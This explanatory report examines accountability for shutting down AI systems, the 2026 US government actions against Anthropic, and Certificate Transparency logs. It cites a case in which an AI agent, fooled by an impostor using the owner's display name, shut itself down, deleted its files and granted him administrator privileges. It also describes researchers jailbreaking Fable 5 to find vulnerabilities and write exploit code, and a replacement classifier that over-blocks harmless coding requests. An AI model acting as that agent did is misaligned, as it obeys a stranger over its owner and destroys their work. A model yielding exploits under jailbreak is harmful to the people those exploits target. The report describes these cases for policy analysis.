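# Transparency logs and appeal rights for decisions to shut down AI systems

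## What shutdown decisions are and what it takes to hold them to account

A shutdown decision is any decision that takes an AI model or agent out of use, wholly or for some of its users. A model is the trained system, such as the one behind a chatbot. An agent is a model with access to tools (a browser, a payment account, a company's files), so it can take actions as well as answer questions. Governments, AI companies, cloud hosts and app stores all make such decisions, sometimes within hours and without giving reasons. The speed is often justified, but a decision that nobody explained, recorded or reviewed may be wrong, and the people it harms may never find out that it was. Other fields, from web security to aviation, faced this problem long before AI did.

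### Revocation, restriction and delisting

Revocation withdraws a credential, licence or permission that a system needs to operate or to be trusted. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a company that licenses out a generative AI system must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer disclose where its output came from. The law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the system itself keeps running wherever else the company licenses it.

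Restriction limits who may use a system, or what they may use it for, while it keeps running. In December 2023 the US road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer driving feature. Perez notes that the "recall" was a software update sent over the air. It added driver alerts and limits on use, and every car stayed on the road.

Delisting removes a system from a store, registry or approved list where others find or buy it. Chinese rules in force since July 2026 require app stores to refuse or delist human-like chatbot apps that break the law. Delisting an app does not change the model behind it.

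A decision's effects can go further than these labels suggest. A restriction can end as a complete shutdown. In June 2026, the US ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Revocation can also spread. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contract-based scheme in which cancelling an agent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. A copy made outside that chain would have no such credential to cancel. It could keep running, but businesses in the scheme would refuse to deal with it.

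### Who decides, and who bears the cost

Private firms shut down AI systems about as often as governments and courts do, at least in the one large count available. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, and asked what, if anything, had stopped the system. In 241 of them something had:

- a company's own decision in 76
- an order from an agency or the executive in 58
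- a court order in 41
- a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider in 34
- a technical cut-off inside the system in 32

Two language models from rival laboratories did the first round of coding, and their codes for this question matched about 80% of the time, so the individual counts are approximate.

Often no single decision-maker can shut down a whole AI system, because an agent's program and the model it calls run on different firms' servers. Stopping either one leaves the other running.

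| Who decides | What it can cut off | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A government | Little directly; it orders one of the others to act | Whatever the recipient of the order does not control |
| The developer | A hosted model's output, one customer's access, or a whole model version | Instructions an agent has already sent; copies on other people's machines |
| A cloud host | The servers that run the model or the agent's program | The same program, restarted with another host |
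| A store or registry | The listing through which new users find the system | The model and the service behind the listing |
| A credential issuer | The certificate or key that other parties check | The agent itself, wherever nobody checks |

A firm that hosts a model also has milder options than switching it off. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, describes the host's options in order of severity. The host can slow down access, suspend a single customer, retire one version of a model with notice or, in a catastrophe, close the platform. Four vendors each offer some of these options.

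Divided control creates opportunities for impostors. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent then shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges.

A shutdown order usually goes to one company, but the losses spread beyond it. The developer loses income. A paying customer loses a tool, perhaps in the middle of a job, and a firm that built its own product on the model loses that product. The order also affects members of the public, such as hospital patients or bank customers, who may not know they depended on an AI system. Perez finds no duty in existing continuity law or AI law to keep essential services running for them while an AI system is down. If only the developer may appeal, most of the people harmed by a mistaken order have no say, and a developer that needs the regulator's goodwill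 may prefer not to appeal.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer or host can shut down only what it still controls. A model is made up of weights, which are numbers produced by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own or rented servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model, but has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms, build the model into an agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that no method exists for rolling back all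 the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a release that OpenAI could not reverse. At the time, the model had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Delisting a model from a hub still makes it harder to find, though a determined user can get it from someone who has stored or reposted it. None of the forty AI-governance instruments that Perez surveyed applies to such hubs. Developers can also hide a watermark or fingerprint in a model to trace its descendants. Tracing a copy does not stop it, however, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that these signals are harder to sustain once the weights are public.

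Most shutdown powers reach only hosted systems. For an open-weight model, the decision that matters is whether to release it. This limit is becoming more important because the best open models are now closer in capability to the best closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. It also benefits users, who can keep running a downloaded copy after a mistaken shutdown, though they can do the same after a justified one.

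### The two errors

Whoever has the power to stop AI systems can misuse it by leaving a dangerous system running or by stopping a safe one. Perez illustrates both errors with the emergency button on an escalator. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator's steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. But a needless emergency stop can also injure riders. Washington's transit authority therefore feared pranksters and at first didn't publicize its buttons, which made riders less likely to stop an escalator in a real emergency. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing caught in it.

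The argument for shutting down a dangerous AI system quickly is that it can do more harm with every hour it runs. An agent can complete a trade or delete a file before its owner has read the notification, and switching it off afterwards doesn't undo what it did. If an authority waits for full proof that a system is dangerous, the harm may already have happened by the time it acts.

Shutting down a safe system also does harm, but the mistake tends to be harder to detect than leaving a harmful system on, which produces victims and incident reports. Once a safe system is off, it can't produce evidence that it was safe, and the official who stopped it can always claim that the order prevented a disaster. Shutdown decisions therefore need review, so that someone goes back and examines whether they were justified.

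The incident data cannot show which error is more common, because the database collects harms in which an AI system played a part. A harmless system that somebody shut down by mistake would not normally appear in it, and a stop that prevented a harm would often go unreported. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of Perez's 1,213 incidents, but given these gaps, that figure is not strong evidence for faster shutdowns.

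A mistaken shutdown can also be hard to reverse. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. According to Perez, rigs still left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of that loss presumably came from the spill itself, but a mistaken AI shutdown could also cause lasting losses, because customers can leave an AI company faster than rigs can leave the Gulf.

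### Five parts of accountability

Accountability for a shutdown decision has five parts: notice, a statement of reasons, a durable record, independent review and a remedy. Much of this comes from older law on how governments must treat individuals. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what people need to contest a government decision that software helped to make, such as a cut in benefits. A company whose model a regulator has switched off has more money and better lawyers, but it needs many of the same things.

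Notice means that the affected parties learn of the decision and when it takes effect. Landau and colleagues treat it as a precondition for everything else. They cite a 1950 Supreme Court ruling that notice must be likely to reach the people concerned and give them a chance to object. An error message on a customer's screen would be unlikely to meet that standard.

A statement of reasons is a written account of the decision, the facts behind it and the rule applied. It has to be specific enough to show the recipient what they would need to prove. In a shutdown, the developer can also use it to identify the fault and start repairing it. Perez proposes that every emergency order also state the conditions for resuming service.

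The durable record preserves the decision and its evidence so that nobody can change them unnoticed. Landau and colleagues want strict version control for automated decisions, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges a decision. Without it, a dispute over a model that has changed since the shutdown order would be hard to resolve. Yet Perez found only one enacted instrument that comes close to such a rule for stopped systems, China's 2026 measures on human-like chatbots. These require a provider that limits or stops a service over a major security threat to store the records.

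Independent review puts the decision before someone who did not make it and can see the evidence. This is difficult with AI because the developer usually knows the most about what its model can do, and it also has the most to gain from keeping the model running. A reviewer without its own technical help would have to choose between the developer's account and the regulator's.

To provide a remedy, the reviewer changes the outcome by lifting the order, restoring access, correcting the public record or compensating for a loss. Remedies for AI agents have barely been worked out. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose that issuers certify an agent's properties and be able to revoke the certificates, but they leave open what recourse should exist when a certificate contains a mistake.

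### What a log does and what an appeal does

A transparency log is a public record to which entries can only be added, designed so that outsiders can detect any deletion or alteration. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certifying high-risk AI systems and publishing each revocation of a certificate in such logs, so that regulators, insurers and operators all see the same status. The logs would provide a durable record of each revocation but would not show whether it was justified, since a log preserves baseless entries as well as sound ones.

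An appeal provides review and, if it succeeds, a remedy, but only for those who bring one. Suppose a registry delists 200 agents in a month, and the owners of ten appeal and six win. The appeals restore six agents and leave 190 decisions unexamined. Without a log, an outsider cannot tell whether the registry delisted 200 agents or 20, or whether it rewrote its files before the hearing. A log without appeals would let the outsider count all 200 decisions, but the six agents would stay delisted. Neither mechanism provides notice or reasons, so the decision-maker must be separately required to give them.

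### Review before and after an order takes effect

US law has long required court approval before some emergency actions and allowed agencies to take others first. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a workplace cannot close the workplace; the Secretary of Labor must first ask a court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order, valid for up to sixty days, where going to court is impracticable. Perez finds agencies with the power to act before court review in almost every field of regulation. A shutdown decision that takes effect before the affected party has had a hearing is an emergency order.

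Review before a shutdown protects a safe system better, because nobody loses anything until someone has tested the case. But it takes time, and it may alert a malicious operator, who could then move the system elsewhere. Shutting the system down first and reviewing the decision afterwards removes the danger at once, but the target suffers the effects of any mistake until the reviewer acts. Deadlines therefore matter a great deal, since a hearing after six months does little for a company whose customers leave within a week.

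A stay suspends a decision while it is under review. If every appeal brought an automatic stay, the operator of a dangerous system could turn it back on just by appealing. But if reviewers could never grant a stay, a company might go out of business before winning its appeal. A compromise is to keep the shutdown order in force unless the reviewer suspends it after an early look at the evidence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, a developer's petition for reconsideration would not stay the order.

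### How emergency powers go wrong

A power to act first and justify later helps officials respond to emergencies, but it also lets them take actions they could not justify. For example, they can cite safety or security as a pretext for a decision made for another reason. In August 2026, a federal court in California held that the US Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by declaring it a national security risk, and had not given the company due process beforehand, according to Techdirt's *administrative procedure act* coverage.

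Selective targeting often accompanies pretext. A regulator orders one developer to shut down a model but spares rivals whose models have the same fault. A single order rarely reveals this, since a regulator has to start with one developer. Showing the pattern requires a record of comparable cases.

An agency can prolong an emergency restriction even after a court blocks it. After losing in the drilling case, the Interior Department withdrew its moratorium and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court ruled that the department was not in contempt, because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI systems lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary.

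There are good reasons to withhold some evidence, such as the working details of a method for defeating a model's safeguards. But secrecy can also hide a botched test or a missing legal basis, and outsiders cannot tell when it does. Perez notes that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models is unpublished and that its legal basis is unstated.

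## Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 two departments of the US government took action against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a supply-chain risk in late February and early March and began removing Claude from military systems. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Claude models. Both departments cited national security and acted before Anthropic could answer. Anthropic sued over the first action and negotiated an end to the second, so much more is publicly known about the first.

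### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday, June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Most of what is known about the episode comes from Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

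The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. If it had been given time to build a nationality check, it might have kept the models available to its American customers.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could do the same.

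Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had the most to gain from them. They also covered only the examples in Amazon's report, so they could not rule out a later jailbreak that exposed more.

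On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations (more than 100, according to Bove). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after the order.

Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government:

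- early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

It is unclear which of these the government demanded. Anthropic describes some of them as a continuation of earlier work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which does not establish what they demanded.

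After the episode, Anthropic asked for binding rules on government involvement in AI releases, with a durable and transparent process that applies equally to every leading developer. It also noted that there is no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no common standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic had just lost its main product for 19 days and has an obvious interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but such a scale would give a reviewer a standard for checking an order. Members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject.

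### The likely legal basis

Anthropic said the unpublished June order was an export-control directive that cited "national security authorities", but did not name a statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because press reports named Lutnick as the official who issued it and the Act is his department's main authority over exports of civilian technology with military uses.

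Under the Act, Commerce can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, and the company then breaks the law if it continues without one. Commerce has sent many such "is informed" letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, telling them to stop supplying particular customers in China without a licence. It does not publish the letters, though it often follows them with a public rule. Secrecy makes sense in those cases because publication would presumably alert the suspect customer and expose the intelligence behind the suspicion.

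The June order fits this pattern poorly. As far as outsiders can tell, it named no suspect customer. It covered every foreign national, a breadth Just Security called unprecedented. The power is also meant for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, but the reported concern was hacking. Commerce may be able to justify this, or may have relied on a different power.

Anthropic would have had a hard time challenging the order in court. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts decisions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter companies usually use to ask judges to strike down arbitrary agency decisions. The exemption does not mention constitutional claims, and US courts are generally reluctant to treat those as barred unless Congress has clearly said so. A company could also claim that an official had plainly exceeded the powers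 Congress granted. Both kinds of claim are harder to win than an ordinary claim that the agency ignored the evidence.

### How the Pentagon dispute began

The Defense Department had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. The department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts and most of the later chronology as undisputed.

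In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

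At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and called the decision final.

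Agencies treated the posts as orders. That same day, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and its procurement agency suspended Anthropic's models on a service that other agencies share. The State Department, the Treasury and others followed within days.

The formal decision came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, completed a four-page memo giving the reasons on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday, and Anthropic received a letter on Wednesday. The department then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the company's products. Claude remained on sale to everyone else, so the designation restricted it rather than shutting it down, though Anthropic could have lost customers far outside the military because of Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

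### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, which differ in whom they cover and how they protect the supplier.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A military procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | That an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product or system |
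| Main safeguards | Consultation; a written finding that exclusion is necessary and milder measures are not reasonably available; an explanation to Congress | Advance notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the Secretary may postpone in an urgent case |
| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Under the 2018 Act, a supplier has 60 days from notice to challenge an exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic took five days, filing two challenges on March 9. One was a lawsuit in San Francisco against the first designation, the two posts and the agencies that had acted on them. The other was a petition in Washington against the second designation.

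### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, 27 days after the posts. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, she found signs that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in the press. Under her injunction, the Defense Department did not have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

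Lin gave her final judgment on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied partly on the two posts, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and politics, and partly on Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown.

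The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. It also said it had kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which would be odd if it wanted to punish speech. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years without recording any supply-chain concern. In her view, the private talks had continued alongside the public punishment, which came after the publicity.

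Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Courts weigh such claims by looking at the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a fuller procedure. A real emergency can justify acting before hearing from the target. Lin's example was freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, where a warning would let the group move it. Without such an emergency, officials who want to label an organisation a security risk must first notify it, disclose their unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. She took this rule from D.C. Circuit cases, the latest of which was nine days old at the time.

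A chance to reply would have been useful here. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the model is running on the department's systems. By the time of the judgment, the government no longer claimed otherwise and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin thought this risk could not be urgent, because the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

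The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage, not an open refusal of contract terms. The department had asserted that no milder measure would work, but its file did not discuss any. Its six letters to congressional committees were identical and omitted the required explanation. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it had used one by Michael instead. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

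Lin set aside the designation and decided that a permanent injunction was also justified. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit rulings

Anthropic has lost twice so far in Washington. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, with oral argument on May 19, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

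On September 25 the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. The news site Bot Mutiny summarised the opinion in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive, so a supplier that can deny a customer some use of its product by shaping how it works may be a risk even if its intentions are good. He accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy is protected speech but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

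The majority also took a different view of Anthropic's control over Claude. The company said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that Anthropic trains each new version and that the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model. A customer that must keep upgrading depends on its supplier's good faith, which may be a sound reason to change suppliers. But because the risk comes with the next version, it is a weaker reason for acting without notice.

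The court nevertheless excused the missing notice. The department sent Anthropic a supplementary notice and its supporting materials on March 19, after the company sued. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority held that Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped, because it had by then made its case and lost. The judges also ruled that the need to move quickly allowed the department to exclude the company first and hear it later.

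Under this reasoning, any agency that issues an emergency order without a required hearing can repair the omission by hearing objections afterwards and rejecting them. Here, the official who heard the objections had announced in February that his decision was final, and he took 76 days. Lin, considering similar omissions under the other statute, would not assume they were harmless just because Hegseth was committed to his decision, since fuller information might have changed his mind.

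Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the Act. She concluded from the verbs around "manipulate" in the definition, such as "sabotage", that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. Katsas and his colleague could reply that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 Act but "adversary" in the older one. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

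On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It objected that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 Act stands, but the one under section 3252 does not.

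### The two actions and the five parts of accountability

| | Export-control order | Supply-chain designation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anthropic learned of the order as it took effect; customers lost access the same day | A threat three days ahead, then social media posts, then a letter |
| Statement of reasons | The government published none; Anthropic gave its own version | A brief letter in March; the supporting memorandum only after Anthropic sued |
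| Durable record | None that outsiders can inspect | The department's file, on a public court docket |
| Independent review | Talks with the department that issued the order | Two courts, with opposite results |
| Remedy | Full access after 19 days, alongside new commitments | A court order against one designation after 27 days; the other still in force |

The February 24 threat gave Anthropic some notice, since the company knew what the department wanted and what would happen if it refused. But it did not know that the department would accuse it of being able to disable Claude during combat, so it could not answer that accusation. Anthropic may also have had some warning in June. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted, but does not date the request.

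The June order did get technical scrutiny. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. That must have helped in the negotiations. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary had already acted on the problem it was checking. An outside reviewer could also have asked whether the old safeguards were good enough to make the order unnecessary.

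Neither process did much for customers. The people who lost Fable 5 in June had no part in the talks. Lin's injunction could lift the order but could not bring back customers who had already left. Before she issued it, one business partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract had replaced Claude with a rival model on work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic about the designation.

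### The case for speed and secrecy

On June 12 the government had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a model that had been on general sale for three days. Officials could not be sure that the technique was as narrow as Anthropic later found it to be. If it had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled humans, each day of delay would have given attackers time to use those abilities. There was also good reason to keep the technique secret until Anthropic had blocked it.

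These arguments justify a fast order better than they justify 18 days of controls. A technical team can test whether older models could do the same things, probably within days. The arguments also give no reason to keep the legal basis, or the conditions for lifting the order, secret. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the kind of threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other companies' models shared the weakness. It conceded that, without broader AI safety rules, the department may have had no tool except private, one-off directives.

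Secrecy also added to suspicion that the government was singling out a company it was already fighting in court. The evidence for this is mixed. Sobhan reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. But Anthropic received an order, which is stronger than a request, and nobody can tell whether the difference was justified without knowing the reasons for both.

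The Pentagon's best argument is about its dependence on suppliers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. An early critique on the legal site Lawfare argued that the designation exceeded the statute but accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a vendor's reliability. The D.C. Circuit majority added that examining every use of Claude by every major contractor would have been slow and uncertain, and that a clean break avoided this.

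All of this supports the department's freedom to stop buying Claude, which Lin never questioned and Amodei had offered to help with during the transition. It is weaker evidence that the department could not wait a week or two for Anthropic's reply. The department allowed up to 180 days for Claude's removal and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. New contracts might have been more urgent than old ones, but the government was under Lin's injunction for five months and showed no harm from it when she asked.

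### What the lawsuit brought to light

Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not see the determination behind the designation until March 19, ten days after it sued. The government eventually filed its whole administrative record on the public docket. In Lin's view, this undermined any suggestion that sensitive information had prevented the government from giving notice.

The file showed that the reasons came after the decision. Every document supporting the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or from the litigation, except for a contractor's background report on the company, which contained no evidence of the alleged risk. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found it hard to reconcile that email with his description of the company as hostile and an unacceptable threat.

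The government also had to defend its technical claims in the lawsuit, and the government dropped the most alarming one. In a declaration of March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after the company had explained how the department runs the model, his next declaration discussed only updates. This suggests that even a short exchange before the decision could have had the same effect.

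The June order has no comparable public file. Outsiders do not know what evidence Commerce had besides Amazon's report, whether it considered a narrower measure or why it chose nationality as the dividing line. They also do not know whether officials lifted the controls because the new classifier had removed the danger, because they accepted that the danger had been small or because Anthropic had offered enough in return. Anthropic's claim about weaker models may well be correct, but no judge has required the government to respond to it.

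Anthropic got its models back in 19 days by negotiating, while nine months of litigation have left one of the two designations in place. Bove notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when an open fight with the administration would have been costly. A developer in that position has little reason to sue just so that others can read the file. If the public is to have a record of such orders, the agency that issues them must be required to keep and publish it.

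## How Certificate Transparency works

A public record of shutdown orders is little use if the agency that keeps it can delete an embarrassing entry without anyone noticing. Web security engineers have been dealing with this problem for more than a decade. Under a scheme called Certificate Transparency, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities publish the certificates they issue in logs that outsiders can check for tampering.

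### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

A browser that connects to a bank's website needs to know that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The website sends it a certificate, a file that ties the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a company or a nonprofit, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers trust hundreds of root authorities. Any of them can vouch for almost any website, so each is a single point of failure, as Treitz (2026) notes in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*.

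In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, traces the intruder from the company's web servers on June 17 to the servers that signed certificates on July 1. The intruder issued the first rogue certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, after it repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with its office records. It revoked the rogue certificates it could find, and by the end of the month its staff believed the incident was over.

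They had missed a certificate that covered every Google subdomain. In August somebody used it to intercept traffic between Google and roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran, which may have exposed their messages and passwords. Google had no way of knowing that the certificate existed. It was discovered on August 28, seven weeks after the first rogue certificate, because a Gmail user posted a warning from his Chrome browser, which ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. A site without that protection might have remained exposed for much longer.

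Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar had kept its log files on servers the intruder controlled and the files showed signs of tampering. Most browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

### From submission to public entry

Two years later, three Google engineers proposed a public record that an intruder or a careless authority could not quietly edit. The design by Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, works as follows:

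1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends a log a draft, called a precertificate. The draft includes a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority also sends the chain of signatures leading back to a root authority that the log accepts, which keeps out spam and shows who is responsible.
2. The log returns a signed receipt at once. Engineers call it a signed certificate timestamp. It commits the operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which is 24 hours by convention.
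3. The authority puts the receipt inside the finished certificate. When a browser visits the website, it checks the log's signature on the receipt.
4. The log adds the new entry to a tree of hashes and publishes a signed tree head, which states the time, the number of entries and a single hash that depends on all of them.
5. Monitors download every new entry and check that the entries produce the hash in the tree head. They also look for certificates that a website's owner never requested.

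Issuing a false precertificate counts as issuing a false certificate, even if the authority never issues the certificate itself. By signing the receipt, the log's operator promises to add the entry to the log. If the entry never appears, anyone holding the receipt can show that the operator broke that promise.

The receipt lets an authority issue a certificate without first waiting for proof that the entry is in the log, according to Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security. The disadvantage is that a rogue certificate can be in use for up to a day before monitors can see it, even if the log works perfectly. That is still much shorter than the seven weeks in the DigiNotar case.

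Anyone can run a monitor, and many website owners hire a company to do it. But some programs download logs without checking them. A proposal to the certificate community, *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, describes two new programs for reading logs, neither of which verified the tree head's signature or confirmed that the entries belonged to the tree. Its author guesses that similar programs may account for most of the traffic. They seem to collect only domain names, so the integrity of the logs depends on the smaller group of readers who check them.

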